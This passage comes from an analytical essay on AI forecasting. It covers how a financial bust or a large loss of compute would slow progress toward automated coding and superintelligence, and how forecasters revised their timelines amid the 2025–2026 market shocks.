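The date of the freeze matters so much because a late freeze comes after nearly all the compute that the Automated Coder needs is already in place. This makes Todd's point about past spending important. If existing orders keep compute growing for two years after a bust at the start of 2027, the freeze doesn't begin until the start of 2029, and the delay to the Automated Coder in this model falls from about nine years to one.

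### Losing nine-tenths of the compute

Another LessWrong analysis used a modified version of the same model to estimate what would happen if an AI company lost 90% of its R&D compute. In the median case, progress from then until superintelligence would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This slowdown is relative to a company whose compute stays at its current level, and it would be greater relative to one whose compute kept growing.

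Earlier forecasting models multiplied all the compute a company had ever spent on training by the efficiency of its current software, which works badly for a sudden cut. Dividing the total by ten implies that the company's best AI instantly gets worse, although the company still has it. Leaving the total unchanged applies each new algorithm to training that finished years ago, so the cut seems to do little harm. The new version applies an algorithm only to compute spent after its discovery. If X is effective training compute, T the compute spent on training each year and S the efficiency of software, then dX/dt = T × S. A cut lowers T, which slows the growth of X but doesn't reduce X itself.

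Progress falls tenfold at first. It then partly recovers, because software keeps improving and makes each remaining unit of training worth more. Eventually X and S grow at the same rate, N times more slowly than they would have without the cut. To add to X at one N-th of the speed with a tenth of the compute, the company must have software 10/N times better than an uncut company at the same level of capability. But better software makes the next improvement harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^β. If research effort has fallen by a factor of k, then N = k × (10/N)^β, which rearranges to:

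N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

With k = 2.5 and β = 1, the slowdown is fivefold. It is about fourfold if β is 0.5 and just over sixfold if β is 2. The true slowdown may be greater, because the model treats AI development as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes have to start over.

Most busts would cut a lab's compute by far less than 90%. Chips keep working after a crash, so a lab would lose that much only if it gave up most of its rented capacity or turned it over to paying customers. If the formula also holds for smaller cuts, losing half the compute lowers research effort by a factor of about 1.3 and, with β = 1, makes progress about 1.6 times slower than under a freeze.

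### Whether automated researchers could make up for lost compute

These estimates all treat compute as the main limit on research. The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI could make up for much of the missing compute with better thinking. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated a company whose compute stops growing just as AI takes over all its research. In the simulation, 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times faster replace each human researcher. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that the company would then make more than three years of AI progress in less than one year through better software alone, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

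Their equation for software resembles the second equation of Whitfill and colleagues, except that research effort combines compute with AI labour, which grows as software improves. With compute fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β), where α is the weight of labour in research. Progress speeds up if λα/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Davidson and Houlden put this ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The values Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, give a ratio of about 0.64. Plausible inputs therefore fall on both sides of 1, though some of the gap could be explained by Davidson and Houlden's estimate also allowing for AI researchers becoming smarter.

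Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addresses the main objection to such an explosion, that AI research needs experiments and experiments need chips. Studies of other industries suggest that extra workers are of limited use without more machines. If AI research were like manufacturing, even unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about sixfold. Forethought finds ceilings below tenfold implausible, partly because those studies looked at more workers, not smarter ones. It also argues that research depends on experiments rather than compute as such, and the same chips can run twice as many experiments when algorithms become twice as efficient. Experiments close in size to the largest training runs have become scarcer over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that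 effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

This argument matters most for a bust that comes late, because a company still needs human researchers and growing compute to reach the point where AI can do nearly all the research. The simulated company also keeps all its chips. Automation would make research much faster, but also more sensitive to a loss of compute. One LessWrong commenter estimated that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about two times slower with human researchers, but about 3.5 times slower once AI did the research, because the cut would also reduce the number of AI researchers.

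### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A participant in an older LessWrong discussion, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, argued that algorithmic progress would stagnate along with compute because it was "just 'compute' in a trenchcoat". In this view, ideas are plentiful, but finding out which ones work requires large amounts of compute. Another participant replied that algorithmic research uses its compute in many small runs, so a pause on giant training runs would barely slow it. That reply applies less to a bust, because a lab short of money would have to cut small runs too.

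*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) supports the first view. In its tests on a small language model, three improvements that work at any scale together saved about 3.5-fold in compute. Its literature review credits the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 10- to 50-fold saving at large scale. A LessWrong critic pointed out that the tests included only one algorithm that supposedly needs scale, and measured the wrong benefit for it. The critic added that researchers first developed the Transformer and the other two largest advances in runs that would take about an hour on a modern chip. Researchers can discover an algorithm in small runs even if it is most valuable at large scale, as long as those runs show how its benefit will grow with scale.

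Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran better tests, training Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. As scale increased, the compute an LSTM needed to match a Transformer rose from about 8 times the Transformer's to 29 times. By extending the trends to the scale of 2023, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. Two changes supplied 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more as compute grows, so their growing benefit explains much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas.

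Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same research to compare progress with and without growing compute. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The slower rate is close to Habryka's guess of half, although almost all of the remaining progress comes from the Transformer. The estimate is also uncertain because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the trends extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute that Gundlach and colleagues used.

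Even if it is right, a bust would leave the labs at their largest scale yet, not at the scale of 2017. Forethought thinks many useful algorithms may still be undiscovered at the larger scale, so researchers could keep finding them for some time after compute stopped growing.

Better training data is another source of progress that may depend less on compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and attributes much of it to data. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily than algorithms that need scale. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A lab can cut that budget as soon as money runs short, while a bust would take years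 to reduce the supply of new data centres.

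## Forecasters' revisions and the market shocks of 2026

Between late 2024 and late 2026, several forecasters moved their dates by well over a year, some later and some earlier, while spending on compute kept growing. Almost all their reasons concerned the models rather than money. The changes were similar in size to the couple of years that Todd had expected a halving of AI share prices to add.

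| Forecaster and period | What is forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, during 2025 | Announcement of a general AI system | July 2031 | November 2033 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, December 2025 to April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid 2028 |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 to April 2026 | Automated Coder | early 2032 | mid 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, during 2026 | Superintelligence | at least most of a decade away | by 2030 |

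These dates are for different events. Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when someone will announce a single system that can, among other things, pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car. Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That could happen well before AI can do most other jobs.

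### Why timelines lengthened in 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. The pessimism soon faded because OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, could do things at which earlier models had failed badly. In January 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. The AI Futures Project then published AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its writers expected superhuman coding about a year and a half later than it happens in the scenario.

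Opinion swung back toward longer timelines in the second half of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) explained why for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation linked to effective altruism. Many people had hoped that RL on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models better at messier work, just as training them to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything. But the reasoning models still could not reliably book a flight. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had more or less ruled out one route to very fast progress.

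Wiblin also relied on Ord's argument that the gains from longer reasoning and more RL would be hard to repeat. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips for ten or a hundred minutes. Other doubts were about automating AI research, since software engineering is only part of what AI companies do and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The AI Futures Project had left this increasing difficulty out of its first model, and adding it made its timelines one to two years longer.

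Wiblin was not confident in this explanation, because whenever one way of using compute had stopped producing gains, the labs had found another. He discussed money mainly as a limit on later growth. By about 2032, AI would be using a large share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff, and the next model might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. Investors might refuse to pay that even if there had been no crash. Wiblin rejected the more extreme view, common in the media and universities, that progress had nearly stopped and that AI companies might be close to bankruptcy.

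### Why timelines shortened in 2026

The AI Futures Project reversed direction within about three months of its December revision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gave faster growth in time horizons as the main reason. Kokotajlo's estimate of their doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5. Kokotajlo also relaxed the requirement for an Automated Coder, which now had to complete tasks that take a person one year, instead of three, with an 80% success rate. If horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo based the change on how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed, so part of the revision came from judgement rather than measurement.

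In August the AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

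The group found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, and it slightly shortened its timelines. It also clarified that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This leaves out government action to slow AI, which was the group's example, and presumably a bust as well. The group could therefore come to think a bust was much more likely without changing these forecasts.

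Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to eighteen.

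Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow as well:

- Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd had expected 23% by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.
- Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026).

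Todd gave two reasons for the errors. The first was that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. The second was that Todd had treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal amounts, when at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd did better on time horizons, predicting that AI would complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, which still looked about right in October. Most forecasters had expected three-hour tasks, a level AI reached in April.

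METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old rate.

Much of this evidence comes from tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where labs can most easily use RL. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The doubt Wiblin described about messier work therefore remains, although much of AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results.

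AI has also begun to speed up that research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarised an assessment of Anthropic in which METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these findings.

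Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called this a strong reason for shorter timelines. Research had roughly doubled in speed through extra AI labour without running short of compute, which ruled out the strictest views about compute as a bottleneck. Davidson still thought that a shortage of compute could hold research back later, or that many new algorithms might appear only as training runs grow. Anthropic achieved its speed-up during a boom, so the speed-up does not show how well automated researchers would do in a bust.

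Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, changed position in the same month. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are much less useful than they seem because they cannot learn on the job as people do, but *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) defended a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

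Other forecasters still disagreed widely. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027, earlier than the August calculation's date for even automated coding. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, but that is a more demanding milestone than the one Patel forecast for 2030, so the two dates are only partly comparable.

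### The 2025 slowdown as a warning of a bust

Longer timelines and talk of a bubble became common at about the same time in 2025. They were easy to connect, because if progress was slowing, revenue would fall short and investors would leave. Progress then sped up, and revenue grew faster than most people had expected. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July.

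Anyone who thought a bust more likely because timelines had lengthened should therefore undo that change. There are still other reasons to expect a bust, since companies can spend more than they will ever earn back even while their models improve quickly. The episode is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the forecasters. The Metaculus forecast moved by more than two years, and within months the evidence pointed the other way. If timelines lengthened in the weeks after a crash, that change could be just as short-lived.

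### The fall in chip shares in July

The first large market shock of 2026 came in July. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, ran a hedge fund called Situational Awareness that had borrowed heavily to bet on makers of memory chips and owners of data centres. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune, in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, that traders worried about spending on AI infrastructure without clear returns had pushed some of these shares down by 30%. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund's sales to raise cash lowered prices further. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, then bought most of the fund's shares in public companies at more than 10% below the market price.

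NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* also put the fund's assets at $45 billion at the start of July and about $10 billion after the sale. Both outlets reported a 67% loss for the month. A 67% loss on $45 billion is about $30 billion, so the widely quoted loss of $35 billion may include something besides investment losses. The fund was still up about 80% for the year, which is consistent with the 439% first-half gain reported in The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, since 5.39 × 0.33 is about 1.8.

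The fund's loss was so large mostly because it had borrowed heavily. Roytburg reported three to four dollars of debt for every dollar of the fund's own capital. A fund with that much debt holds four to five dollars of shares per dollar of capital, so a 13% to 17% fall in those shares would cost it 67% of its capital. The fall in chip shares is a better measure of how much investors' view of AI had changed. The Decoder noted that the market recovered soon after the forced sale.

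The economist Tyler Cowen, writing in The Free Press, did not find the fund's losses particularly worrying. He noted that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and that people kept building homes after the housing bubble burst. Cowen accepted that one or more AI companies might go bankrupt, but expected the foundation on which they build their models to keep growing. However, Americans started nearly three-quarters fewer homes in 2009 than in 2005, and a fall of that size in data-centre construction would matter a great deal for timelines even if the industry survived.

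Spending on AI did not visibly fall after July. Nvidia reported record revenue, double that of a year earlier, for the quarter ending in late October. Because customers order chips months in advance, this shows that they had not cancelled large orders, but not that they were still placing as many new ones. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) described investors in October as pulling back some funding and looking for proof that AI would be profitable. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, had backed away from a planned stock-market listing. By late November, however, Anthropic had completed a very successful one. Investors seem to have become more selective without withdrawing from AI altogether.

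This makes July a partial test of the argument that finance is an indicator of AGI. Share prices fell because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, and sceptics such as Bouchard would treat that kind of fall as evidence against near-term AGI. Over the next four months, AI solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics and METR reported faster growth in time horizons. Anyone who had lengthened their timelines because of the sell-off would have moved them the wrong way. However, this is only one case, and the fall was short and forced selling made it worse, so a longer decline might be better evidence.

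There is no sign that the July market shock left labs with less money for compute and researchers, so it does not test the argument that funding is an input to AI progress. Progress continued, but that is no evidence that it would continue through a real cut in spending.

Forecasters seem to have paid little attention to the sell-off. The AI Futures Project published its August update about two weeks after the fund's forced sale, and the three forecasters who wrote it gave no reasons involving share prices for their forecasts. One of them, Brendan Halstead, had become more optimistic about capital spending on AI since December.

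### Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's revenue

The second shock was a fall in Nvidia's share price caused by a scandal. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that Huang resigned as chief executive in November after admitting to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, and that the board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump called for it. *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported the rise that followed, which reversed a fall of about 25%. The fall is not evidence about when AGI will arrive, and it was too brief to affect the supply of compute.

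Trump's intervention may indicate how the US government would respond to a crash. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz wrote that Trump intervened because the market had dropped so much. If so, this modestly supports the guess in the earlier forum debate that governments would step in if private money ran out. But Trump is also a close friend of Huang's, and pressing a board to rehire someone costs far less than paying for data centres. Mowshowitz gave the market drop one sentence in the newsletter's introduction.

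OpenAI's revenue could matter more than either fall in share prices. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and Todd put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $65 billion in September, so customers were clearly still willing to pay for AI. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was equivalent to nearly $44 billion a year. If revenue stayed flat and investors stopped covering losses on that scale, OpenAI would have to cut spending, and it could cut research fastest.
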